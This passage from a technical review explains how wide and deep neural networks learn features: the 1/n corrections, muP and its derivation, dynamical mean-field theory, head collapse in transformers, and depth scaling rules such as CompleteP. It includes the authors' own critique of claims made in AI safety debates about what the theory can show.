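At fixed depth, γ vanishes with increasing width for every s below 1, which agrees with Yang and Hu's two-way classification. But if depth grows in proportion to n^(1−s), γ stays constant and the network still learns features. At s = ½, for example, a network four times as wide must be twice as deep to keep γ constant. Yang later pointed out that Yang and Hu's paper had already described an equivalent family, so Yaida's main addition is the rule for depth.

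For GPT-3's dimensions, γ is 0.008 at s = 0, 0.87 at s = ½ and 96 at s = 1. So whether the corrections look small depends as much on the parameterization as on the network's shape.

The simple network shows how the expansion fails near muP. Under Yaida's rules, its final kernel is √(4 + 32/n^(1−s)) for the same starting values. At s = 1 the kernel no longer depends on width and equals exactly 6, but the first four partial sums of the series are 2, 10, −6 and 58. Physicists call such a system strongly coupled. Stopping after a few terms is useless here, so theorists need methods that do not start from the frozen kernel.

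### Is the theory accurate only when little is learned?

AI safety researchers have argued with Roberts and Yaida about whether the expansion is useful for understanding the networks they worry about. One critic's main objection is that the expansion becomes accurate only as L/n becomes small, which also reduces feature learning. Large models learn many features, so describing them would presumably take far too many terms of the series.

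The critic is right that the theory becomes less accurate as feature learning increases, since one ratio controls both. But as that ratio shrinks, the error shrinks faster than the feature learning does. If the correction is 10%, the error is of order 1%, so there is a range in which the theory describes real but modest feature learning.

Roberts and Yaida reply that practical networks fall in this range. They cite ratios of about 0.01, or at most 0.1, for networks from simple classifiers to GPT-3. This is the weakest step in their case, because they infer the size of the changes from the network's shape instead of measuring them. The convolutional networks of Vyas and colleagues were still far from their kernel at 1,024 channels, which suggests the changes can be large in wide networks too.

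The critic also argues that a network should improve as it gets wider, and that if it gets worse, the parameterization is at fault. On this view, the theory mostly describes the damage done by a bad scaling rule. Atanasov and colleagues' experiment supports this argument, since widening hurt under the NTK rule and helped under muP.

Roberts and Yaida answer that the NTK rule is close to common practice and that finite-width networks learn features under either rule. The second point is right and corrects a common misreading of the infinite-width theorems. The first is only partly convincing, because Yang and Hu showed that the standard parameterization approaches a kernel limit if the learning rate falls as 1/n, whereas practitioners choose learning rates empirically.

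Roberts and Yaida add that more feature learning always brings more variation between seeds, even under muP. Yaida's own formulas weaken this argument, because feature learning scales as L/n^(1−s), while variation between seeds scales as L/n for every s. Under muP, where s = 1, widening a network of fixed depth therefore reduces the variation without reducing feature learning, and the trade-off is unavoidable only under the NTK rule.

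Their last argument is that networks trained under muP may be harder to make safe because they are harder to analyze. The corrections under muP are strongly coupled, so the book's methods can't give a formula for the trained network. This is a good reason to study the NTK rule as a solvable model of feature learning, but it would justify training real systems that way only if the loss in performance were acceptable and the formulas were accurate for transformers. If developers use another rule, a solution for the NTK rule gives little assurance about their models.

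### Letting the data reshape a Bayesian kernel

Another way to add finite-width effects replaces gradient descent with Bayesian inference and lets the width and the number of training examples grow together. Huang and Deng call the effects of finite width and finite data the key frontier beyond idealized limits, and this approach addresses both. Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, use it to approximate deep nonlinear networks. In their theory, a fully connected network with one output still predicts like a kernel method, but with the kernel

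adapted kernel = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_L × infinite-width kernel.

The data determine the L numbers q₁ to q_L, one for each hidden layer. At infinite width with a fixed dataset they all equal 1.

Baglioni and colleagues tested the theory on standard image datasets, with up to about ten layers and a thousand training examples. On handwritten digits they used layers of 200 neurons, or up to about five examples per neuron. They drew networks from the Bayesian distribution by a slow random search and compared their training and test errors with the predictions. The predictions were very accurate overall, but failed when depth and dataset size were both large. In networks with more than five layers, the search could also get stuck for long periods in a state that the theory does not describe.

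This test uses real data, unlike that of Guillen and colleagues, but the task is easy and the networks are not trained in the ordinary way. The kernel's learning is also limited, because multiplying a kernel by one number does not change which inputs it treats as similar. If the model assumes noise-free labels, the number cancels out of the average prediction, which is Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ y with the Bayesian kernel in place of Θ, and affects only the spread around that average. Consistent with this, Baglioni and colleagues find that the better test performance under muP comes mainly from a smaller spread rather than better average predictions.

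In their theory of convolutional networks, the data can give different weights to different pairs of image patches. In the fully connected case, the data only rescale the kernel, which still treats all input directions alike. The rescaled kernel would therefore do no better than the original at finding the single relevant direction among the 100 in the earlier cubic example.

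## How can an infinitely wide network learn features?

To find that single direction, a network's hidden weights must move by an amount that does not shrink as the network widens. The 1/n scaling described earlier achieves this. Applied to the small network f = (1/√n) Σ aᵢwᵢ, it gives

f = (1/n) Σ aᵢwᵢ, with learning rate nη.

The derivative of f with respect to wᵢ is now aᵢ/n, so a gradient step subtracts nη × e × aᵢ/n = ηe aᵢ from wᵢ. The width cancels. In the same way, the step subtracts ηe wᵢ from aᵢ. With K = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ² + wᵢ²) as before, multiplying out gives

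f′ = f − ηeK + η²e²f
K′ = K − 4ηef + η²e²K.

These are the updates from the kernel example with every factor of 1/n removed. The NTK is now K/n, and the larger learning rate cancels the 1/n. At infinite width the network starts from f = 0 and K = 2. With a target of 2 and η = 0.1, training goes as follows.

| Step | Output f | K | Output if K stayed at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 2.080 | 0.400 |
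| 2 | 0.743 | 2.389 | 0.720 |
| 3 | 1.055 | 2.801 | 0.976 |
| 5 | 1.551 | 3.596 | 1.345 |
| End | 2 | 4.39 | 2 |

K more than doubles, regardless of the network's width. In the first step, a neuron with aᵢ = 1 changes its activation by 0.2 at any width. Width matters only through the random starting values. A network of width n starts with an output of about 1/√n and a K that typically differs from 2 by about 2/√n. At a width of 10,000, these deviations are about 0.01 and 0.02.

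### The network as a moving cloud of neurons

Each neuron in this network is a point in a plane, with coordinates a and w. At the start, the points form a cloud with a spread of 1 in every direction. A gradient step multiplies a + w by 1 − ηe and a − w by 1 + ηe. The error e is negative throughout this example, so the cloud stretches along the line a = w and narrows across it. By the end of training, its spread is about 2.05 along the line and 0.44 across it. At infinite width, the shape of the cloud determines the output, and no individual neuron affects it.

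Several groups introduced this description in 2018 for networks with one hidden layer and any activation function φ. A neuron then has an outgoing weight a and a list of incoming weights w, and the output is

f(x) = average of aφ(w·x) over the distribution of neurons.

With very small steps, a neuron at the point (a, w) moves with velocity

v(a, w) = −η Σ eᵢ ∇[aφ(w·xᵢ)],

where the gradient is with respect to a and w, and eᵢ is the error on training example i. If ρ is the density of neurons, then ∂ρ/∂t = −∇·(ρv), the equation for a fluid that flows without gaining or losing material. Neurons affect one another only through the errors, which depend on the whole distribution. This is the mean-field limit.

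Such a distribution can develop structure it lacked at the start. Simon and colleagues cite work in which groups of neurons specialize in different features of the data. When the target depends on only a few directions in the input, as in the earlier cubic problem, the first-layer weights grow along those directions.

The fluid equation assumes infinitesimal training steps as well as infinite width. Yang and Hu take only the width to infinity. They keep the steps discrete because practitioners usually make steps as large as they can, and because settings such as batch size disappear when the steps become infinitesimal.

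### Deriving muP

In a network with several hidden layers, dividing the output by n is not enough, because different layers need different learning rates. Yang and Hu describe the possible rules by exponents. In each layer, the weights that the network uses equal n^(−a) times the trainable weights, whose initial standard deviation is n^(−b). The learning rate is ηn^(−c). The exponents a and b can differ between layers, while c is the same for all of them. (These exponents are unrelated to the outgoing weights a above.)

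Many choices of exponents amount to the same rule. Raising every a by some number θ, lowering every b by θ and lowering c by 2θ leaves the course of training unchanged. It is easier to compare the initial size of the weights as the network uses them, and the learning rate that those weights effectively receive. For plain gradient descent, with constant factors left out, these are:

| Layer | Initial size, SP and NTK | Initial size, muP | Learning rate, SP | Learning rate, NTK | Learning rate, muP |
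|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1/n | 1 | n |
| Hidden | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1/n | 1/n | 1 |
| Output | 1/√n | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n |

The column for the standard parameterization (SP) uses the largest learning rate that remains stable as the width grows.

The sizes in the muP columns follow from a difference between random weights and learned ones. Microsoft Research's *On infinitely wide neural networks that exhibit feature learning*, a companion article to Yang and Hu's paper, explains this difference using the sums that neurons compute. With random initial weights, the n products that a neuron adds up mostly cancel, leaving a total of about √n times the size of one product. But a weight update is built from the activations that the training data produced, so when similar activations arrive again, the products mostly share a sign and the total is about n times the size of one product.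 This tendency of updates to point in the same direction as the activations they act on is geometric alignment, which is unrelated to AI alignment.

Suppose the output weights have size n^(−p), and a hidden layer's effective learning rate is n^(−q). A gradient step changes that layer's activations by about

n^(−q) × n^(−p) × n = n^(−r), where r = p + q − 1.

The factor n^(−p) is the size of the gradient reaching the layer, and the factor n comes from the sum of same-signed products. In the first layer the inputs have a fixed length, so the factor n is absent and r = p + q. If r is positive, the change in the layer's activations during training shrinks to zero as the width grows. If r is negative, the activations explode. The network can learn features at infinite width when r = 0.

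The standard parameterization has p = ½, so a learning rate of 1/√n would give r = 0 in the hidden layers. But such a step shifts the activations in the direction of the output weights, so the output changes by a sum of n products of size 1/√n, all with the same sign. The sum is of size √n, which grows without bound as the width increases. Keeping the output finite requires a learning rate of 1/n, which makes r = ½, so the features stay fixed in the infinite-width limit.

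Yang and Hu fix this by making the initial output weights smaller by a factor of √n, so that p = 1. The same shift in the activations then changes the output by n × 1/n = 1, and the hidden layers can use a learning rate that does not depend on width. The first layer would still be frozen at this rate, so they raise its rate by a factor of n. The result is the maximal update parameterization, or muP. They tested the prediction about stability by training two-hidden-layer ReLU networks on CIFAR-10. The highest learning rate at which training remained stable fell as 1/width in the standard parameterization and stayed constant in muP.

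They also proved that muP is the only stable rule of this type under which every layer learns as much as possible and the initial output weights are as large as possible. If a feature-learning rule gives some layer a smaller update, that layer keeps its initial weights in the limit.

"Maximal" refers only to powers of n. The student network described at the beginning, with an output multiplier of α = 30, used the 1/n scaling, yet its weights hardly moved. A rule with r = 0 guarantees that feature learning does not vanish as width grows, but the network may still learn features only slightly.

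### The kernel-or-features theorem

The exponent r also decides on which side of Yang and Hu's two-way classification a rule falls. For any rule that is stable (activations and outputs stay finite) and lets training change the output, they proved that:

- if r = 0, the network learns features;
- if r > 0, training follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel.

Here r is the smallest of the layers' values. It cannot be negative in a stable rule, so there is no third case. The theorem also rules out a more complicated training process when the features stop moving. In particular, no rule of this type has an infinite-width limit in which the change in the output is a nonlinear function of the error but depends only on the current outputs. The 1/n corrections to the kernel theory therefore describe finite networks rather than another infinite limit.

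The proof covers the tanh activation function and a smooth function that approximates ReLU as closely as desired. The rule can fail for linear networks. If only the first layer of a linear network with one hidden layer is trained, its features change but its output still follows a fixed kernel. Golikov and Yang later extended the theorem to non-Gaussian initial weights. Optimizers such as Adam transform the gradients before using them, so *Tensor Programs IVb* replaces the ordinary kernel with a nonlinear version for them.

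A feature-learning limit must start as the zero function and then follows a single deterministic path. Researchers often train several copies of a network from different random weights and treat disagreement among the copies as a sign of uncertainty. The machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio points out in the Microsoft Research article that this method fails in the limit because all the copies agree.

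Feature learning also allows two networks with the same outputs to respond differently to the same training step. In a kernel limit, the current outputs and the fixed kernel determine how the step changes the function. Yang and Hu give the example of two ReLU networks that both output zero on every input. One is freshly initialized, and a training step changes its output. In the other, earlier training has pushed every neuron into the range where ReLU returns zero, so its gradients vanish and the same step does nothing.

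### What dynamical mean-field theory calculates

The theorem shows that a feature-learning limit exists, and dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) provides equations for it. *Lecture Notes on Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Networks* (Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2023) derives these equations with a method that physicists developed for disordered materials. The method follows one typical neuron through training and replaces its interactions with all the others with averages.

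With one hidden layer, let h(x, t) = w·x be a neuron's input sum at time t, and let g = aφ′(h) be the sensitivity of its contribution to that sum. Training changes the neuron according to

h(x, t) = h(x, 0) − η ∫ Σ eᵢ(s) g(xᵢ, s) (x·xᵢ) ds
a(t) = a(0) − η ∫ Σ eᵢ(s) φ(h(xᵢ, s)) ds,

where the integrals run over all earlier times s. The starting values are Gaussian. Two averages over neurons summarize the layer at each moment:

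Φ(x, x′) = average of φ(h(x))φ(h(x′))
G(x, x′) = average of g(x)g(x′).

Φ is the feature kernel, and G is the corresponding table for gradients. Together they determine how the output changes:

df(x)/dt = −η Σ eᵢ [Φ(x, xᵢ) + G(x, xᵢ)(x·xᵢ)].

The expression in square brackets is the NTK, up to a factor of n. It is constant in the kernel limit, but here the errors change the neurons, the neurons change Φ and G, and these change the errors, so all the equations must be solved together. One approach is to guess Φ and G, simulate many sample neurons, recalculate the averages, and repeat until they stop changing.

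Deeper networks have the same structure, but each layer depends on Φ from the layer below and G from the layer above. These tables must also compare activations at different times, because a middle layer's inputs change during training.

There is a further complication, because a network uses each weight matrix W twice, once to compute its output and once, transposed, to send gradients back. After an update, a layer's activations therefore contain a term like Wᵀz, where z is a gradient from the layer above. When the network next multiplies by W, it produces WWᵀz, whose i-th entry is

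zᵢ × (sum of the squared weights in row i) + random terms.

The sum in brackets is close to 1, so an almost exact copy of the old gradient reappears in the next forward pass. Yang and Hu show that dropping such copies gives the limit of a different algorithm, which uses a separate random matrix for the backward pass. The DMFT equations include extra terms to track these copies.

Atanasov and colleagues report a test of the theory on a linear network trained on two classes of CIFAR photographs. The DMFT solution reproduced the feature kernels across five layers after training, which the NTK limit could not do.

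### What a solution costs

With N inputs and T time steps, each table in a deep network has (NT)² entries. For a thousand inputs and a thousand steps, that is 10¹² entries per table in every layer. A network with one hidden layer requires only comparisons at equal times, which reduces this to N² entries per step.

Exact calculation is harder still. For most activation functions, the averages have no closed formula, and errors from estimating them by random sampling build up over training. Polynomial activation functions allow exact formulas, but Yang and Hu note that the degree of the polynomials grows at least like 2ᵗ after t steps, which is about a million when t = 20.

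Linear networks with one hidden layer are an exception. Yang and Hu proved that an infinitely wide one with d inputs and k outputs behaves exactly like a network with d + k neurons and suitable nonrandom starting weights. The infinite network in the opening table has one input and one output, so two neurons are enough. If their starting weights (a, w) are (√2, 0) and (0, √2), they start at f = 0 and K = 2 and reproduce every number in the table.

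Solving the full equations is infeasible for a language model trained on trillions of tokens. Approximating the limit by training a wide finite network usually takes less computation. In practice, researchers can use the limit to show that networks should converge as they widen and to work out how to scale their settings, but they can rarely use it to predict a large model's features without any training.

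### Early tests on words and handwriting

Yang and Hu first compared their formulas with networks of width 1,024 and 4,096, trained for a few steps on random data, and the results matched. For realistic tasks, they used the shortcut for linear networks.

One experiment used Word2Vec, an early method that learns a list of numbers, or embedding, for each word by predicting words from their neighbors. The embeddings were trained on two collections of Wikipedia text and tested on analogies, such as which word is to "queen" as "man" is to "woman".

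| Analogy accuracy, % | Width 256 | Width 1,024 | Infinite width, muP | Kernel limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection (71,291 words) | 41.58 | 42.56 | 43.31 | 0.0 |
| Larger collection (142,276 words) | 54.24 | 55.69 | 56.45 | 0.0 |

The finite networks' scores rose toward the muP limit's score as width increased, and at width 1,024 they were within a percentage point of it. The kernel limits scored zero, as the theory predicts. The test uses the hidden embeddings, which remain random in a kernel limit, so the answer is a random word. The test therefore shows that the kernel limits learn no embeddings, but it does not measure how well they predict text.

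The other task is fairer to kernels because it measures the network's final answers. Omniglot contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. The network saw one example of each of five characters and had to classify new examples, so guessing would score 20%. Yang and Hu first trained it on many such tasks to find weights that adapt after a few gradient steps. The kernel limit of the linear network reached 41.68%, while a finite network with only eight hidden neurons reached 64.54%. Wider networks came closer to the muP limit, which also beat the kernel limit of a nonlinear ReLU network.

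These experiments helped overturn a common belief that large width prevents feature learning. Simon and colleagues now describe the opposite view as widely accepted. But the experiments used linear networks with a single hidden layer, so they provide little evidence about the features a transformer learns.

### Does the theory ignore the data?

Skeptics in AI safety discussions have objected that results about wide networks hold for almost any dataset. They argue that a theorem that covers both Wikipedia and random characters cannot explain structure that a network learns only from meaningful data.

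The derivation of the muP scaling rules does not depend on what the training examples contain, but the DMFT equations do. The inputs enter these equations through the products x·xᵢ and the labels through the errors eᵢ, and both affect every neuron throughout training.

Pehlevan and Bordelon solve a case in which the influence of the labels is explicit. A linear network with one hidden layer and output multiplier α learns from inputs that have length 1 and are all perpendicular to one another. Write y for the list of labels, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. After training,

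feature kernel = I + (√(1 + 1/α²) − 1) yyᵀ,

where I, the identity matrix, is the kernel before training. The entry of yyᵀ for two inputs is the product of their labels. With four inputs labeled ½, ½, −½ and −½, all pairs start with a similarity of zero. Training makes inputs with the same label more alike and pushes the two groups apart. On a scale from −1 to 1, the similarity within a group ends at 0.001 for α = 10, 0.09 for α = 1 and 0.69 for α = 0.1.

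If someone shuffles the labels, the same formula predicts groups that match the shuffled labels. The theory converts one description of the data into another without identifying which patterns are meaningful, and skeptics could count this against it. But gradient descent doesn't identify them either, as Nam and colleagues' experiment with shuffled labels showed, and a theory of training should reproduce that behavior. Explaining why text or photographs contain learnable patterns is a separate problem, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that real data still lack a simple characterization.

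The objection applies more strongly to the use of a kernel to describe features. Suppose two inputs produce the activations (1, 1) and (1, −1) in a layer of two neurons, while in another network the same inputs produce (√2, 0) and (0, √2). The feature kernels are identical, so they don't show that each neuron responds to a single input only in the second network, a difference that interpretability researchers care about.

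A full DMFT solution gives the distribution of individual neurons' activations as well as the kernel. It could predict, for instance, that 3% of neurons respond strongly to a certain set of images, but someone must still work out what those images have in common. If every dog in the training set stands on grass, the neurons could be responding to dogs or to grass, and the solution can distinguish the two only if a researcher includes images of dogs indoors or of empty lawns.

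Circuits, groups of connected neurons that together perform a step of a computation, are harder to recover in the mean-field limit. Each neuron in a layer of width n contributes about 1/n of the output, so any fixed number of neurons contributes nothing at infinite width. A circuit can appear in the limit only as a pattern shared by a sizable fraction of each layer. If a real model uses five particular neurons for a task, the limit has no counterpart for them.

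The limit could still become more informative if researchers found a compact description of the structure in text. They could put that description into the equations in place of the raw examples and calculate which similarities a wide network would learn. They could then use interpretability methods to check that prediction inside a trained model.

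## What happens to a transformer as its heads, head size and depth grow without bound?

Each layer of a transformer divides its attention computation among H heads of size N, so the transformer's width is n = HN. Width can grow through larger heads or more heads, and the limits differ. All the heads in a layer come to do the same thing when their size goes to infinity, but they stay different when their size is fixed and their number goes to infinity. The infinite-depth limit involves another choice, which determines whether the weights inside each layer still learn.

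### Attention heads, keys and queries

A transformer layer has two blocks, and each adds its output to the residual stream. One is a small network with a single hidden layer, which processes every position in the text separately. The other is the attention block, which moves information between positions. Each of its heads multiplies the residual stream at every position by three learned matrices, which gives three lists of N numbers: a query, a key and a value. The score between positions s and s′ is

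score(s, s′) = (query at s) · (key at s′) / (N or √N).

The softmax function converts the scores for position s into positive weights that add up to 1. The head then outputs the weighted average of the values. If all the scores are equal, the head averages evenly over the text. If one score is much higher than the rest, it copies information from that position, which might hold the subject of the verb at s.

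### Why infinitely large heads need a factor of 1/N

Before training, keys and queries are unrelated random vectors, so each attention score is a sum of order √N, where N is the head size, and the original transformer divided it by √N. During training, gradient steps move keys toward the queries and queries toward the keys. If every entry changes by an amount of order 1, the effects on the score add up to order N, as they do for weight updates in the derivation of muP. This is the usual argument for muP's rule of dividing by N.

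*Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics* (Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan, 2024) shows that this argument is incomplete, because the √N rule also works in the forward pass if training moves each entry by only 1/√N. The N changes then add up to N × 1/√N = √N, and dividing by √N gives a change in the score of order 1.

The two rules differ in the backward pass. A score divided by √N is √N times as sensitive to the residual stream as a score divided by N, so the gradient passed back through it is √N times as large. This factor is 8 for a head of size 64 and grows without bound as N increases. The gradient starts to diverge at the second training step, because at the first step a head's output is still unrelated to the gradient and almost no signal passes through the keys and queries. Smaller initial key and query matrices would prevent the divergence, but the scores would then start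 at zero in the limit, as they do under the 1/N rule. Bordelon and colleagues conclude that stable training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with infinite head size requires the 1/N rule.

### Why the heads become copies of one another

A single score is enough to illustrate the effect. Suppose a training step adds c times the query to the key, and c times the old key to the query. Under the 1/N rule,

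new score = (1 + c²) × old score + c × (|key|² + |query|²)/N.

Scores start with a spread of about 1/√N across heads, which is 0.125 for N = 64 and zero at infinite N. As N grows, each squared length divided by N approaches 1, so the new score approaches 2c in every head. Under the √N rule, with steps smaller by a factor of √N, the new score is approximately the old score plus 2c. The old scores have a spread of about 1 at any head size, so the scores in all heads shift by about the same amount and keep their initial differences.

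Bordelon and colleagues use dynamical mean-field theory to extend the result for the 1/N rule to a whole training run by induction. At initialization, the similarities among a head's keys, among its queries and among its values are the same in every head. If they are the same up to some step, the rest of the network responds to every head in the same way, so they are also the same at the next step. The individual weights still differ between heads, but all the heads in a layer have the same attention pattern and the same effect on the residual stream, so 16 heads do no more than one would.

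The test used vision transformers, which treat patches of an image like positions in a text, trained on CIFAR-5M, a large set of synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10. After 2,500 steps, the variance of the attention scores across heads fell as 1/N² under the 1/N rule, so doubling the head size divided the variance by four. Under the √N rule, the variance did not fall. The induction predicts that the variance vanishes under the 1/N rule but does not give the rate. The measured rate is steeper than the 1/N rate of untrained heads.

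Collapse may also hurt performance. In small language models that started from eight heads of size 8, enlarging the heads reduced the loss much more under the √N rule, where heads stay different, than under the 1/N rule. These models were weak, with losses of around 5 after 10,000 steps. Bordelon and colleagues also trained them with Adam, which their exact theory does not cover.

Head collapse would rule out the common interpretability method of explaining a behavior by finding the heads responsible for it. For example, one head might copy a name from earlier in the text while another attends only to the previous word. In a collapsed layer, every head would have the same attention pattern. Deleting any one of 16 heads would remove a sixteenth of the layer's effect, and a task that needs two different patterns would need two layers.

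### Infinitely many heads of fixed size

If the head size N stays fixed while the number of heads H grows, each attention score is a sum of only N products, so its randomness does not average out. Each head therefore starts with its own attention pattern. The randomness does average out in the residual stream, which receives the sum over all heads. Bordelon and colleagues show that throughout SGD training, the network's outputs and feature kernels are deterministic in this limit, while the heads follow a distribution, as neurons do in the mean-field limit.

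In two-layer vision transformers with heads of size 4, adding heads lowered both the loss and the variation between random seeds. Early in training, the squared difference between a model's outputs and the estimated limit fell as 1/H, where H is the number of heads, but this convergence slowed as training went on. *A Mean-Field Analysis of Multi-Head Self-Attention under Cross-Entropy Training* (2026) studies a masked attention model, in which each position can use only part of the text. It proves a bound on the gap between a model with finitely many heads and the limiting equation over a fixed training time, in terms of the number of heads and the step size.

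Earlier theories did not isolate the number of heads in this way. According to *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026), the kernel theory of attention under the usual softmax scaling sends the hidden widths, number of heads and key size to infinity together.

Real language models are closer to the many-heads limit, because developers usually widen them by adding heads. GPT-3 has 96 heads of size 128 in each layer. At a fixed head size, dividing the scores by N instead of √N only changes them by a constant factor, and the argument for collapse does not apply.

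However, a fixed head size does not guarantee that trained heads learn different functions. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) solves a model with a single attention layer in which heads specialize in stages and some become redundant. The redundant heads add lasting noise to the output unless the function that normalizes the scores suppresses them. In another setting, where a model performs regression on examples in its input, redundant heads are harmless.

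The many-heads limit is also an imperfect guide for interpretability. It could describe a type of head that makes up 5% of a layer, but it has no counterpart for a single head out of 96 that a real model relies on. Similarly, the mean-field limit has no counterpart for a circuit of five neurons.

### Two ways to make a transformer infinitely deep

The factors of 1/√L and 1/L introduced earlier are two cases of one rule, which multiplies each block's output by a power of the number of layers L:

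new stream = old stream + L^(−α) × block output.

(This α is unrelated to the output multiplier of earlier sections.) At initialization, the L contributions are random and partly cancel, so their sum has size √L × L^(−α). During training, the changes in the blocks' outputs work together, so each layer needs to change the stream by only 1/L for the total change to be of order 1. A block's own output must then change by L^(α−1). Up to constant factors, this gives:

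| | α = ½, 100 layers | α = ½, infinite depth | α = 1, 100 layers | α = 1, infinite depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random part of the stream at initialization | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Change in one block's output during training | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Below α = ½ the initial stream grows without bound, and above α = 1 the changes inside the blocks do.

At α = ½, the stream diffuses but still learns features, because many tiny changes add up. However, Bordelon and colleagues show that the weights inside each block are effectively frozen at infinite depth, much as they are in the kernel limit. These weights include the key and query matrices, so attention scores can change only when the stream entering the block changes. If the head size also becomes infinite, the scores stay at zero throughout training, and every head averages evenly over all positions.

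At α = 1, where the stream follows a smooth path given by a differential equation, the blocks do learn, including their attention weights. But they add almost nothing to the stream at initialization, so the initial feature kernel has less structure. In the vision transformers of Bordelon and colleagues, 64-layer models started with a kernel noticeably different from that of four-layer models and learned more slowly at first, but the final kernels were similar.

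### Which exponent works better in transformers?

Researchers have disagreed about the exponent α. Greg Yang and coworkers favored ½ because it keeps the features of different layers diverse, and they doubted that any exponent would let developers reuse a shallow model's training settings in a deep one. *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues for α = 1.

Their argument concerns how a block depends on its own weights. Suppose a block multiplies the stream by two numbers, w₁ and w₂. If training changes these by Δ₁ and Δ₂, the product changes by

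w₂Δ₁ + w₁Δ₂ + Δ₁Δ₂.

The linear approximation leaves out the last term. Each Δ is of order L^(α−1), so at α = ½ the last term is about 10% of the others with 100 layers and 1% with 10,000. Each block therefore becomes linear in its own weights as depth grows, which is the lazy regime again. The last term keeps its relative size only at α = 1. Dey and colleagues call their version of this rule CompleteP, for complete feature learning. It combines muP's width scaling with α = 1 and includes rules for the other settings of AdamW, a standard variant of Adam.

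They trained transformers with between 2 and 128 layers on 300 million tokens (word fragments) each. Only at α = 1 did the best learning rate and initial weight size stay roughly constant as depth increased. They then trained larger models on 20 tokens per parameter, which is close to the most efficient use of computing power. The largest, with about 1.5 billion parameters outside the embeddings, gave these results:

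| | Loss, 32 layers | Loss, 179 layers | Benchmark accuracy, 32 layers | Benchmark accuracy, 179 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| muP without a depth rule | 2.302 | 2.386 | 54.3% | 52.0% |
| α = ½ | 2.326 | 2.417 | 54.3% | 50.1% |
| α = 1 (CompleteP) | 2.286 | 2.330 | 55.2% | 54.3% |

CompleteP saves an estimated 11.8% of the computation that muP needs at 32 layers, and 34.4% at 179 layers. It also makes narrow, deep models more practical. At this size, the loss stays within 1% of the best value down to a width-to-depth ratio of about 12, compared with 39 for muP. Smaller models trained on 200 tokens per parameter also did best with CompleteP.

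This strongly supports α = 1 as a practical rule, but it is weaker evidence that its infinite-depth limit is inherently better. Dey and colleagues tuned the training settings on two-layer models and reused them at every depth. They attribute muP's growing disadvantage to those settings no longer suiting the deeper models. Retuning at 179 layers might narrow the gap, although such rules are meant to make retuning unnecessary.

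Zhou and Bordelon (2026) argue in *Sliding Networks* that developers need not choose between diverse features and learning inside blocks. When blocks learn as they do at α = 1, the random part of the stream has a size of about √(n/K), where K is the total number of hidden neurons in all the blocks. Developers usually make each block's hidden layer about four times as wide as the stream, so K = 4nL and the random part shrinks as depth grows. If n/K stays constant instead, both the randomness and the learning remain. For example, a developer could make the stream eight times as wide, the hidden layers twice as wide and the network four times as deep. This multiplies the parameters in the blocks by 64, the same as enlarging all three fourfold.

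Their measurements of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, show that randomness matters in a standard design. At initialization, the squared contributions of the blocks add up to about 100 times the squared size of the input embedding, whereas in the smooth limit the embedding would dominate. After training, the blocks' contributions partly point in the same direction but remain individually large. Diffusion therefore describes such a model at initialization more accurately than a smooth path does, though this doesn't show which starting point leads to a better model.

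On CIFAR-10 and a small collection of Shakespeare's writing, Zhou and Bordelon estimate that a constant n/K needs about 20% fewer parameters than the smooth recipe to reach the same training loss. The Shakespeare task is a poor test of depth, however, because the best shape they tried at equal parameter budgets merged all the layers into one wide block.

### Does the order of the limits matter?

A prediction about large networks is more useful if it does not depend on whether width or depth grows first. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (Zhang and Hayou, 2026) proves this independence at α = ½. The network has no nonlinear activation function, uses muP for its width, and trains only the weights inside the residual layers. After a fixed number of gradient steps with clipping, a common technique that caps the size of each step, the output approaches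 the same deterministic value however width n and depth L grow. The typical error is at most a constant times 1/√n + 1/√L.

This result requires clipping because, without it, the average squared output after one step goes to infinity with depth at any fixed width, as a few very unlikely initializations produce enormous outputs. The limits still agree without clipping in the weaker sense that the probability of the output being far from the common value goes to zero. Zhang and Hayou also trained networks with five nonlinear activation functions for ten steps. The proof does not cover these networks, but their outputs converged along five different ratios of width to depth.

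For α = 1, the corresponding theorem covers nonlinear networks. Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, study residual networks whose blocks have one hidden layer of M neurons. They assume a smooth activation function, a fixed dataset, a fixed number of training steps and a form of gradient clipping. M must grow at least in proportion to the stream's width n, and at least as fast as log L. The network then approaches a single limit, with an error of order

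1/L + √(n/(LM)) + 1/√n.

With GPT-3's dimensions and M = 4n, the three terms are about 0.010, 0.051 and 0.009, before they are multiplied by unknown constants. If the shape is chosen to minimize the bound, the error falls in inverse proportion to the sixth root of the number of parameters, so halving the error takes 64 times as many parameters. In experiments with ten random training examples and 15 steps, the error in the residual stream varied with n and M as predicted.

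Chaintron and colleagues note that their analysis extends formally to attention blocks with a bounded head size. The bound they prove is of little numerical use for a language model, because its constants grow faster than exponentially with the number of training steps and examples. The theorems also keep the number of steps fixed, whereas developers train larger models for longer.

None of these results shows that training reaches a good solution. In *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers*, Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues (2026) study whether it does for infinitely many layers and heads, with depth scaled as at α = 1. They simplify the transformer to a stack of attention blocks, set the key matrix to the identity and add a trainable offset to the queries. For infinitesimal gradient steps, they prove that the training path exists and is unique. They also prove that the loss falls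 exponentially to its global minimum if the part of the neural tangent kernel that comes from the value matrices is positive definite at the start and the initial loss is small enough.

Barboni and colleagues show that many kinds of data, including randomly drawn tokens, satisfy a criterion that supports the kernel condition. The condition on the loss is more restrictive, because it requires training to start close to a solution. A language model starts with random weights and a high loss, so the theorem does not explain why its training succeeds.

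## How closely do trained networks match their wide limits?

The error bounds in theorems about infinite networks are too loose to show whether a network of realistic size is near its limit, so researchers have to measure this. Because they can't train an infinitely wide transformer for comparison, they train the same architecture at many widths and check whether its behavior stops changing as width increases.

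### The founding test

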